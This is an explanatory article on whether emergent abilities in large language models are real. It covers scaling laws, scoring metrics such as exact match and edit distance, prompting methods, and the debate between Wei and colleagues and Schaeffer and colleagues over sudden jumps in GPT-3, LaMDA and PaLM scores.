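# Sudden abilities in large language models: whether they are real, and how testing can hide what a model can do

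## How language models are scaled, prompted and scored

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts a large body of text well. People then use it to answer questions, write code or do arithmetic. As developers have built larger models and trained them on more text, the models' predictions have improved at a steady, measurable rate. On some tasks, however, small and medium-sized models did no better than guessing, and then a larger one did well. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Researchers have since argued about whether such jumps come from changes in the model or from the way people test it.

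### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which made 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

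In pre-training, the first stage of training, software compares these probabilities with the token that came next in a real document. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.61 for 0.01, and zero for a probability of 1. The average penalty over many tokens is the pre-training loss, measured in nats. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody could always guess the next word of a text they had not read.

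### Scaling laws and training compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law in model size. When data and training time were ample, the loss was L = (Nc/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant, so each doubling of N multiplied the loss by 0.95. This relationship is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues extended the trend to a hundred times more computing power and saw at most a slight departure from it.

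A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. The version most in use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and took account of size and data together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fit was wrong, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

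A model's size and the amount of training data also determine how much computation training takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single additions and multiplications. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

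Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their law. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With the corrected constants, the formula gives it a loss of 1.97. A model with 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, the same 20 tokens per parameter, takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and has a predicted loss of 2.81. Using about thirty thousand times more compute therefore lowers the predicted loss by 0.83 nats, which raises the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the right token from about 6% to about 14%.

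The estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token is good enough for most purposes. Hoffmann and colleagues checked it against a fuller count on six models, and the two agreed to within about 10%. The estimate is still standard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it, counting only the parameters that are active for each token (in some designs, most are inactive at any moment). The report puts the operations that the estimate leaves out at about 2% of the total.

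*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local empirical model, because the slope can differ from one range to another. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why the loss should follow a power law at all. Two teams also drew different advice from their fits. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have made both about 3.2 times larger. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sums make up a tiny part of that text, so the average can fall smoothly whatever happens to the model's arithmetic.

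### How testers score an answer

A downstream task is a specific task, such as arithmetic or answering exam questions, rather than predicting text in general. To test a model on one, researchers need a rule that turns its answer into a number. Several rules are common, and they can give quite different impressions of the same model's ability. Two small questions, with invented probabilities, show how the rules work.

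The first is 47 + 85, which equals 132. Suppose that each digit is one token. The model assigns a probability of 0.9 to 1 as the first digit. For the second digit, it assigns 0.5 to 2, which is what a pupil who forgot to carry would write, and 0.4 to 3. After a 3, it assigns 0.8 to 2 as the last digit. Software that always picks the most likely digit will write 122, although the correct answer had a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288.

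The second question asks which planet is nearest the Sun: (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars or (D) Earth. The model gives a probability of 0.25 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.03 to C and 0.02 to D. The other half of the probability is on tokens that are not options. The usual procedure discards that half and rescales the rest to add up to 1 (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). That leaves 0.50 for Venus, 0.40 for Mercury, 0.06 for Mars and 0.04 for Earth.

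| Score | Rule | 47 + 85 | Nearest planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the whole answer is identical to the right one, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 (the model writes A) |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 1 if the right option has the highest probability, otherwise 0 | 0, if 122 is among the options | 0 |
| Brier score | Squared gap between the probabilities and the truth; lower is better | 0.51 | 0.62 |
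| Token edit distance | Number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Loss on the right answer | Minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability | 1.24 | 1.61 |

For the planet question, the Brier score adds up the squared gap between each option's probability and its correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others: (0 − 0.50)² + (1 − 0.40)² + (0 − 0.06)² + (0 − 0.04)² ≈ 0.62. Lower is better, and a model that spread its probability evenly over the four options would get 0.75, so this model does better than an even spread even though its accuracy is zero. The arithmetic question has no list of options, so its Brier score can only be computed for a yes-or-no outcome, whether the model writes 132, and the result is (1 − 0.288)² ≈ 0.51.

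If the model improves slightly, so that it assigns a probability of 0.5 to 3 and 0.4 to 2 for the second digit of the sum, the loss on the right answer falls from 1.24 to 1.02, while exact match rises from 0 to 1. One explanation of the sudden jumps is based on this difference between the two scores.

When the options in a multiple-choice question were whole phrases, Brown and colleagues usually compared the average probability per token, so that a long option did not lose merely by being long. The score a model can get by guessing also depends on the kind of test. A model that knows nothing will get about 25% of four-option questions right, but it will hardly ever get a sum right if it has to write the answer itself.

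### Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. Brown and colleagues distinguished three kinds. A zero-shot prompt gives only an instruction, such as "translate English to French". A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically between 10 and 100 in their tests. The model processes the examples as part of the text it continues, and its parameters do not change.

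Including examples in the prompt can make a large difference to a model's score. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, its score rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. The effect can also depend on the size of the model. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, a few-shot prompt lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20% and raised the largest model's by 10%. A reported score is therefore incomplete without the prompt used to get it.

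A model can also be prompted to write out intermediate steps of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. For the sum above, it might write "7 + 5 = 12, write 2 and carry 1; 4 + 8 + 1 = 13; the answer is 132". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) obtained such steps by putting worked solutions into the few-shot examples. *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes both this method and a simpler one, in which the tester adds a line such as "Let's think step by step". With either method, the model runs once for every token of its reasoning, so a problem with more steps gets more computation.

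### Base models and post-training

A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. Most models that the public uses have also gone through post-training, which, unlike prompting, changes the model's parameters. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes answers like the higher-graded ones more likely.

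Post-training can take little compute. *mSFT* (2026) calculates that it took between 0.3% and 0.5% of all training compute for OLMo 2, an open family of models in three sizes. Developers who rely heavily on reinforcement learning will use more, since the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts at least 8 FLOP per parameter for each token generated during reinforcement learning, two to generate it and six to learn from it. Researchers disagree about whether so little compute could add a new ability or only makes an existing one easier to elicit.

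### Steep is not the same as unforeseen

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that calling an ability "emergent" involves two claims. The first is sharpness, meaning that the score rises from nothing over a short range of scale (model size, data and compute). The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said beforehand at what scale the rise would come. The two are often discussed together, but either can be true without the other.

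Suppose every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scores 2%, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 80%, and a forecaster who had seen only the smaller models predicted that the jump would come in that range. The rise is steep but was foreseen. Now suppose a score had been rising by one point with each tenfold increase in compute, and then began rising by six points per tenfold increase. A chart would show no sudden jump, but anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have been wrong. The second case is more worrying for a developer deciding which precautions a new model will need.

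It is also hard to tell how steeply a score rises from a chart with few points. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, is more than thirteen times the size of the second largest, with 13 billion. If the smaller of these two models fails at a task and the larger succeeds, the score may have jumped at some size in between or risen gradually across the whole range.

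### One family of models, or one product after another

Claims about scale come from two kinds of comparison. In the more controlled kind, researchers train a family of models that differ in size and as little else as possible. Brown and colleagues trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Pythia, a research family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, also used 300 billion tokens for each model. This does not isolate size perfectly, because larger models then have fewer tokens per parameter. The smallest GPT-3 had 2,400 and the largest fewer than two. Another family, Cerebras-GPT, kept the ratio near 20, so its larger models were trained on more data.

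The other kind of comparison is between this year's product and last year's. Almost everything may have changed between the two, and the number of parameters can be a poor guide to how much they differ. Chinchilla and one version of Meta's Llama 3 both have 70 billion parameters, but *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta reportedly trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinchilla. The spread among smaller models is wider still. A table in *ÜberWeb* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens with Qwen3-8B, which has the same nominal size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens with about 36 times the compute. Developers also tend to change how they select the text, how they do the post-training, and which prompts and tools they use in testing.

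When a new product can do something its predecessor could not, that alone is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an ability may appear at a smaller scale in models trained on better data, so the threshold depends as much on the model family and its training as on the ability. But for anyone deciding whether a product is safe to release, what matters is the change from one product to the next, whatever caused it.

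### The question

There are at least four possible explanations for a score that stays near chance through several sizes of model and then rises steeply. The first is that the larger model has an ability that the smaller ones lacked and that their scores did not predict. The second is that the ability improved gradually but the scoring hid the improvement. The third is that a model can learn some skills abruptly during training, even while its overall loss falls smoothly. The fourth is that the ability was already there but the prompt did not bring it out. More than one of these can be true, and the explanation may differ from task to task.

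## The case that new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Researchers set out the case for sudden abilities in 2022, using models that developers have since replaced. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted policymakers to understand that a developer could work out roughly what loss a larger model would reach before paying to train it, but could not tell which particular tasks it would be able to do. They thought that being able to predict the loss would encourage developers to build larger models, and that not knowing the models' abilities in advance would make the results of releasing them hard to foresee.

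### Smooth loss and sudden arithmetic

Ganguli and colleagues' best-known example is GPT-3's arithmetic. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, to a seasonal average, and its performance on a single task to one day's weather, which varies much more. They added that it was not clear when or why such jumps happen.

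The scores came from Brown and colleagues, who gave every model 2,000 random problems of each kind and accepted only exact answers. They also checked whether the largest model could have memorised the sums. Only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions appeared in the training text. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. Other abilities grew more evenly in the same family of models. Scores for unscrambling words, for example, mostly rose smoothly with size.

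Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples. The first was the performance of Gopher, a family of DeepMind models, on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, little better than guessing, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The second was a group of Google models that wrote short computer programs. The share of programs that worked rose very little as model size increased a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters. This is a weaker case, since the largest model still failed 87% of the time and the improvement was less abrupt.

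They also described a kind of surprise unrelated to a model's size. People can type anything into a language model, so its developer may not know about an ability until somebody happens to ask for it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

### BIG-Bench and a measure of suddenness

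A few striking examples cannot show how common sudden jumps are. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, made it possible to look at a wider range. Its creators proposed two measures of how a score changes with scale, called linearity and breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas:

Linearity = I / (root mean square of the steps)

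Breakthroughness = I / (root median square of the steps)

To calculate these measures, researchers order the models by size and record each step, the change in score from one model to the next. I is the gap between the best and worst scores, and it is negative if the smaller of those two models got the best score. The measures differ only in how they calculate a typical step. One very large step raises the mean of the squared steps but barely affects their median, so a task on which nearly all the improvement comes at once gets a high breakthroughness.

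*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The scores rise by 85 points in total, in steps of 5, 10 and 70. Here, dividing the total rise by the median step, 10, gives a breakthroughness of 8.5. Dividing it by the root mean square of the steps, about 41, gives a linearity of about 2.1. If the scores had risen from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, both measures would have been 3.

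Breakthroughness also depends on which models the researchers tested. Suppose they add two smaller models to the example, and both score 5%. The steps are now 0, 0, 5, 10 and 70, the median falls to 5, and breakthroughness doubles to 17, although the larger models' scores are the same. Abilities will therefore tend to look more sudden in model families that include many tiny models.

According to Berti and colleagues, the BIG-Bench paper found high breakthroughness on tasks such as detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and a modified form of arithmetic. It also found that the leaps disappeared under scores that gave partial credit, which later became the main objection to the claim that abilities appear suddenly.

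The two groups of tasks seem to differ in at least one other way. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern, and plotted scores against perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Accuracy rose gradually on the linear tasks, but on the breakthrough tasks it rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.08 nats. At the same point, models with 30 and 175 billion parameters began to separate the right options from the wrong ones in the probabilities they assigned. This evidence is at most suggestive because there were only six breakthrough tasks.

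### The thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported

Wei and colleagues called these abilities "emergent" and gave the term its usual definition. They took the general idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that large systems can behave in ways that their parts do not suggest. They concluded from their definition that no one could predict an emergent ability just by extending the trend in smaller models' scores.

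"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plotted published results with one point for each model, showing training compute on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical. Plots against the number of parameters had much the same shape. A task counted as emergent if scores stayed close to chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. On a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's scores rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and those of LaMDA, a family of Google models, did so at about 10²³.

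The table below gives some of their thresholds. Its last two columns set each against the next smaller model in the same family.

| Task | Family | First model to succeed | Training compute (FLOP) | Next smaller model | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 6.7 billion | 1.9 |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion | 14 |
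| BIG-Bench arithmetic | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 29 billion | 5 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13 billion | 14 |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7 billion | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7 billion | 43 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 62 billion | 9 |

"Succeed" covers a wide range here. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 is in the first row although it solved fewer than one in ten three-digit problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers truthfully, with questions chosen to catch out GPT-3. No GPT-3 model of any size did better than chance on it. Neither did the smaller Gopher models, but the largest scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

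Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. They judged 67 to be emergent, while scores on 58 rose smoothly and on 45 no model beat chance. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because they had too few questions. The researchers found no clear pattern in which abilities were emergent. Tasks labelled as analogical reasoning, word meaning or social reasoning were often emergent. A fairly low share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were, which surprised the researchers because some of the first examples of emergence had come from arithmetic. Their smooth group includes several simple arithmetic tasks. It also includes the task on chemical elements, which had high breakthroughness, so sorting by hand and measuring breakthroughness can give different results.

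Wei soon published a list of 137 examples, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, but the evidence is thinner than that number suggests. BIG-Bench supplied 67 of the entries, and individual MMLU subjects supplied another 51. Of those 51, 44 come from comparing the same two Chinchilla models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. A single pair of models is weak evidence that high-school geography and marketing are separate abilities, each with its own sudden onset.

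### Word in Context

The most instructive of these is a test called Word in Context. Each question contains two sentences that share a word, and the model has to say whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, the answer is no for "bank" in "they sat on the bank of the river" and "she paid the cheque in at the bank". Guessing gets half the answers right.

GPT-3 could not do the task. With one solved example in the prompt, the largest version scored 48.6%. With several, it reached about 55% on the development questions, but Wei and colleagues note that this small advantage did not hold on the official test set. Brown and colleagues gave a possible explanation: GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of a word can draw only on the words before it. A bidirectional model can also use the words that follow, which they thought might help with tasks that involve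 looking back and comparing two passages. They suggested building a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3, and also mentioned denoising, which trains a model to restore damaged text.

Chinchilla, which used more compute than GPT-3, also scored at chance when given one example. Google later trained PaLM, a family of three left-to-right models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, did clearly better than chance without the design change Brown and colleagues had proposed. Google trained all three models on the same 780 billion tokens, so the rise in score from the 62-billion to the 540-billion model is fairly good evidence that size made a difference.

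This shows that GPT-3's design did not rule out success, but not whether a different design would have succeeded sooner. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model called T5 + UDG scored 77.9% after training on the task itself. Megatron-Turing NLG scored only 51.3% with one example and 58.5% with several, although it has 530 billion parameters, almost as many as the largest PaLM. A high parameter count therefore did not guarantee success either.

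This episode shows the risk of reading too much into a flat curve. Scores at chance across eight sizes of GPT-3 looked like a sign that the design was missing something. Brown and colleagues offered this only as a possible explanation, but a forecast of PaLM's result based on it would have been wrong.

### Techniques that help only larger models

Wei and colleagues extended their definition from tasks to techniques, calling a technique emergent if it helped large models but made no difference to small ones or made them worse. Chain-of-thought prompting was one example. In LaMDA, it beat an ordinary prompt only at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute or more.

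Another example was fine-tuning on instructions, which lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them only at around 70 to 100 billion. A third was asking a model to judge whether its own proposed answer was true or false, as a way to tell which of its answers were right. This worked better than the usual methods only in the largest model the researchers tried, which had 52 billion parameters.

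Such results matter to anyone who tests methods on small models to save money, because a method that fails on a small model may still work on a larger one. The larger model need not be enormous, however. Training a model to write out the intermediate steps of eight-digit addition began to help at just 40 million parameters.

### What Wei and colleagues conceded, and what they did not

Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability has a fixed threshold. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, despite using more compute. They suggested better training data and differences in design as likely reasons, but nobody had tested these one at a time because it would have cost too much. Similarly, the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA used almost exactly as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3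 but, unlike that model, was still near zero on the BIG-Bench arithmetic test.

The model size needed for an ability can also fall once researchers know that the ability is possible. Soon after the first results on instructions, another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. A short extra stage of training with denoising was enough to produce emergent results on several BIG-Bench tasks. Denoising, the objective that Brown and colleagues had pointed to, therefore mattered for at least some abilities.

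Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the right answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. In all six, the loss improved while the scores were still close to chance. The smaller models were therefore improving in a way the scores did not measure, which complicates the case that the abilities appeared suddenly.

They did not think this ruled out emergence. On the three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the loss curve also bent at about the scale where the score rose sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the *wrong* options had been falling along with the loss on the right one, which Wei and colleagues attributed to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose as they did. This is some of the better evidence for a real change, because the small models' improvement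 in loss had apparently done little to help them tell right answers from wrong. It comes from only three tasks, though, and one of them had 32 questions, which at an accuracy of 50% gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also addresses the suggestion that jumps appear because exact match gives no credit for a nearly right answer. It agrees that this could hide gradual progress on long answers, but argues that it would not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps should suddenly rise. Three tasks with written answers also still showed a jump under scores that gave partial credit. Most importantly, many of the jumps were on classification tasks such as MMLU and Word in Context, where the model chooses from a list and no answer is partly correct.

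That reply answers the complaint about partial credit, but not the broader complaint that choosing an option is itself all-or-nothing. A model can get much closer to choosing the right option without its score changing, as in the example of the planet nearest the Sun. Schaeffer and colleagues based their objection on this broader complaint.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that there were few compelling explanations for why a real threshold might exist, and they offered only intuitions. A problem that takes a certain number of sequential steps might need a model with at least a proportional number of layers, since each layer performs one stage of the computation. A test of general knowledge might need a model with enough parameters to store the facts. Neither idea is enough to predict the size at which a given ability should appear.

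### From "not seen" to "not predictable"

In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Wei and Tay (2022) wrote that "no model showed smooth improvement in behavior on any of these tasks," referring to arithmetic, exam questions and Word in Context. Most of the model families they plotted had gaps like the one between GPT-3's two largest models. Gopher and Chinchilla each came in four sizes and PaLM in three. Between the two largest Gopher models, compute rose 43-fold and the MMLU score rose from about 25% to 60%. If that gain were spread evenly, the score would rise between six and seven points with each doubling of compute. Improvement must have sped up at some point, because the smaller models had hardly improved, but it could still have been gradual.

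For the same reason, the thresholds in the table are upper limits. Each is the size of the smallest tested model that succeeded, but a model between that size and the next smaller one tested might have succeeded too. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) states that its own method can identify emergence only at the sizes tested.

LaMDA provides stronger evidence because it comes in thirteen sizes, from 2 million to 137 billion parameters. The long flat stretch in its arithmetic scores is hard to dispute. Even here, the model with 68 billion parameters used five times as much compute as the one with 29 billion, partly because Google also more than doubled the training text.

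Later researchers filled in some of the gaps by combining models from many developers. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) argues that a smooth but steep S-shaped curve can look like a break when only about five models cover a huge range of scale. The study found smooth curves on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and it could often forecast the rise using models that scored only slightly better than chance. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transitions across 12 benchmarks and thousands of models. This result doesn't rule out sharp jumps within each model family, because pooling families that jump at different sizes can produce a gradual curve.

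An ability not seen in smaller models may still be predictable, because a forecaster may have more to go on than earlier scores on the same task. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got only 8% of three-digit additions right, but it could already do about half of the two-digit ones. Someone who had looked at both scores would have had good reason to expect better three-digit addition from a model with thirteen times as many parameters, though perhaps not a score of 80%. The falling loss on the right answers was another possible clue, although Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict where the scores would rise. They were also looking back over published results, so their curves show that extending the flat line of earlier scores would have failed, but they provide little evidence about how forecasters with other information would have done.

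## The case that the jumps come from how answers are scored

On six tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, its loss on the right answers had been improving while the scores were still close to chance. To explain such mismatches, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a family of models can get steadily better at producing each token of an answer while the score computed from those tokens stays flat and then rises sharply. They thought the choice of score was the main cause of the apparent jumps, and that having too few test questions and too few large models made the jumps look sharper. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

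### From one token to a whole answer

The argument starts from the assumption that a model's loss per token falls as a power law as the number of parameters, N, increases:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a constant and α is negative. The power law is only an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token, the chance of getting one token right is exp(−loss). To score 1 on exact match, the model has to get all L tokens of the answer right. If its chance of getting each token right is independent of how it did on the others, the chances multiply:

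exact match ≈ exp(−loss)^L

The expected number of wrong tokens, which is roughly the token edit distance, is simply L times the chance of an error:

expected wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − exp(−loss))

The table below applies both formulas to a five-token answer. The losses are invented and halve each time the model becomes ten times larger.

| Relative size of model | Loss per token | Chance that each token is right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
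|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

Between the first two models, the expected number of wrong tokens falls by 1.2, the biggest improvement in the table, but exact match rises by less than two points. Between the last two, that number falls by only 0.4, but exact match rises by 24 points. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would conclude that the models learned the task late, even though most of the progress came early.

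The length of the answer affects the model size at which the score rises. With a one-token answer, exact match would equal the third column and climb from 20% to 90% with no flat stretch. With a ten-token answer, every exact-match figure would move down one row, so a model would need to be ten times larger to get the same score. This fits the results for GPT-3, which began to solve three-digit sums at a smaller size than four- and five-digit ones.

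Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares these jumps to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height gets close to a metre. He adds that reasoning tasks are especially likely to show this pattern, because one mistake in a long chain of thought can ruin everything after it.

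### Two limits of the formula

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false, but said the approximation still gave curves of the right general shape. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Suppose a model gets 45% of its tokens right because it solves 45% of the problems perfectly and gets every token wrong in the rest. Its exact-match score would be 45%, not the 1.8% in the table. In this extreme case, partial credit and exact match would rise together, so changing the score would not remove a jump. The explanation therefore depends on errors being fairly spread out across answers, which only experiments can show.

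The formula also has trouble producing jumps as steep as some of those reported. If the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, exact match can never rise by more than 25 percentage points over a tenfold increase, however long the answer is. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% when the number of parameters increased about thirteenfold. Under the formula, the loss on the answer would have to fall to about one-eleventh to produce that rise. With a four-token answer, the chance of getting each token right would rise from 53% to 95%. That improvement is large under any scoring method, although exact match exaggerates it.

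Scaling laws for text do not predict such a fall. Under the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers the average loss on text by only 16%. But the loss on arithmetic answers may have fallen much faster, since it need not follow that average.

### Tests too small to record a success

A test with 100 questions cannot record any score between 0% and 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit, one divided by the number of questions, the test's resolution. The smallest model in the table gets 0.03% of answers right, so it would score zero on 97% of such tests. The next model, at 1.8%, would still score zero on about 16% of them. If both scored zero, a chart would show two models that seemed unable to do the task, followed by one that scored about 13%.

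The smallest model would get about one in 3,000 questions right, so a test would need about 9,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. On 2,000 problems, the number Brown and colleagues used for each kind of arithmetic, this model would score zero about half the time. Giving partial credit for each correct token makes a small test much more informative. A hundred five-token answers contain 500 tokens, and the smallest model would get about 100 of them right.

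Instead of writing more questions, researchers can test a model on each question many times. *Unlock Predictable Scaling from Emergent Abilities* (2023) does this to measure very low success rates and forecast from them.

### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option and there is no long string of tokens to get right. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form. Let Z be a continuous measure of how well a model does on a question, such as how far it favours the right option over the best wrong one, and let τ be the level that Z must exceed for the answer to count as correct. The test reports only

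A = P(Z > τ)

which is the probability that Z is above that level. On the question about the planet nearest the Sun, for example, Z could rise a good deal before the result changed.

But a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If some questions are easy and others are hard, models will cross the threshold for them at different sizes, and the average will rise gradually. It will rise steeply only if models cross the threshold for many questions at about the same size. That is plausible for Word in Context, where every question calls for the same skill, but less so for MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

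### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 because anyone could query the models. At the time, OpenAI offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt.

They then scored the same answers in two ways. By exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed flat as the models grew and then jumped, while by token edit distance the models improved steadily with size. Because the answers were identical, the difference must come from the scoring. Roughly as the formulas predict, each extra digit cut exact match by about the same factor and added about the same amount to the edit distance.

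Next, they generated more questions to see whether the small models' scores were really zero. On both tasks, every model did better than chance, even when scored by exact match. This is strong evidence that the smaller models had some ability to do these sums.

Berti and colleagues object to the chart of this second test. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. On answers of three to five digits, accuracy rose from under 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest, and Berti and colleagues see no reason to say that such a jump has disappeared.

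The logarithmic axis makes sense, though, because the formula gives the logarithm of exact match as −L × loss. If the loss falls smoothly, the score should follow a smooth curve on that axis. On an ordinary axis, 0.03% would also look the same as zero. The chart supports the claim that the small models were making progress, but the final rise is still just as large for someone who wants to use the model for sums.

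Some critics also suggested that abilities look sudden only because charts plot model size on a logarithmic scale. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replotted the arithmetic scores on a linear scale and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also argued that a logarithmic scale suits these charts because developers usually increase model size by a multiple. Each PaLM model, for example, is about eight times larger than the one before.

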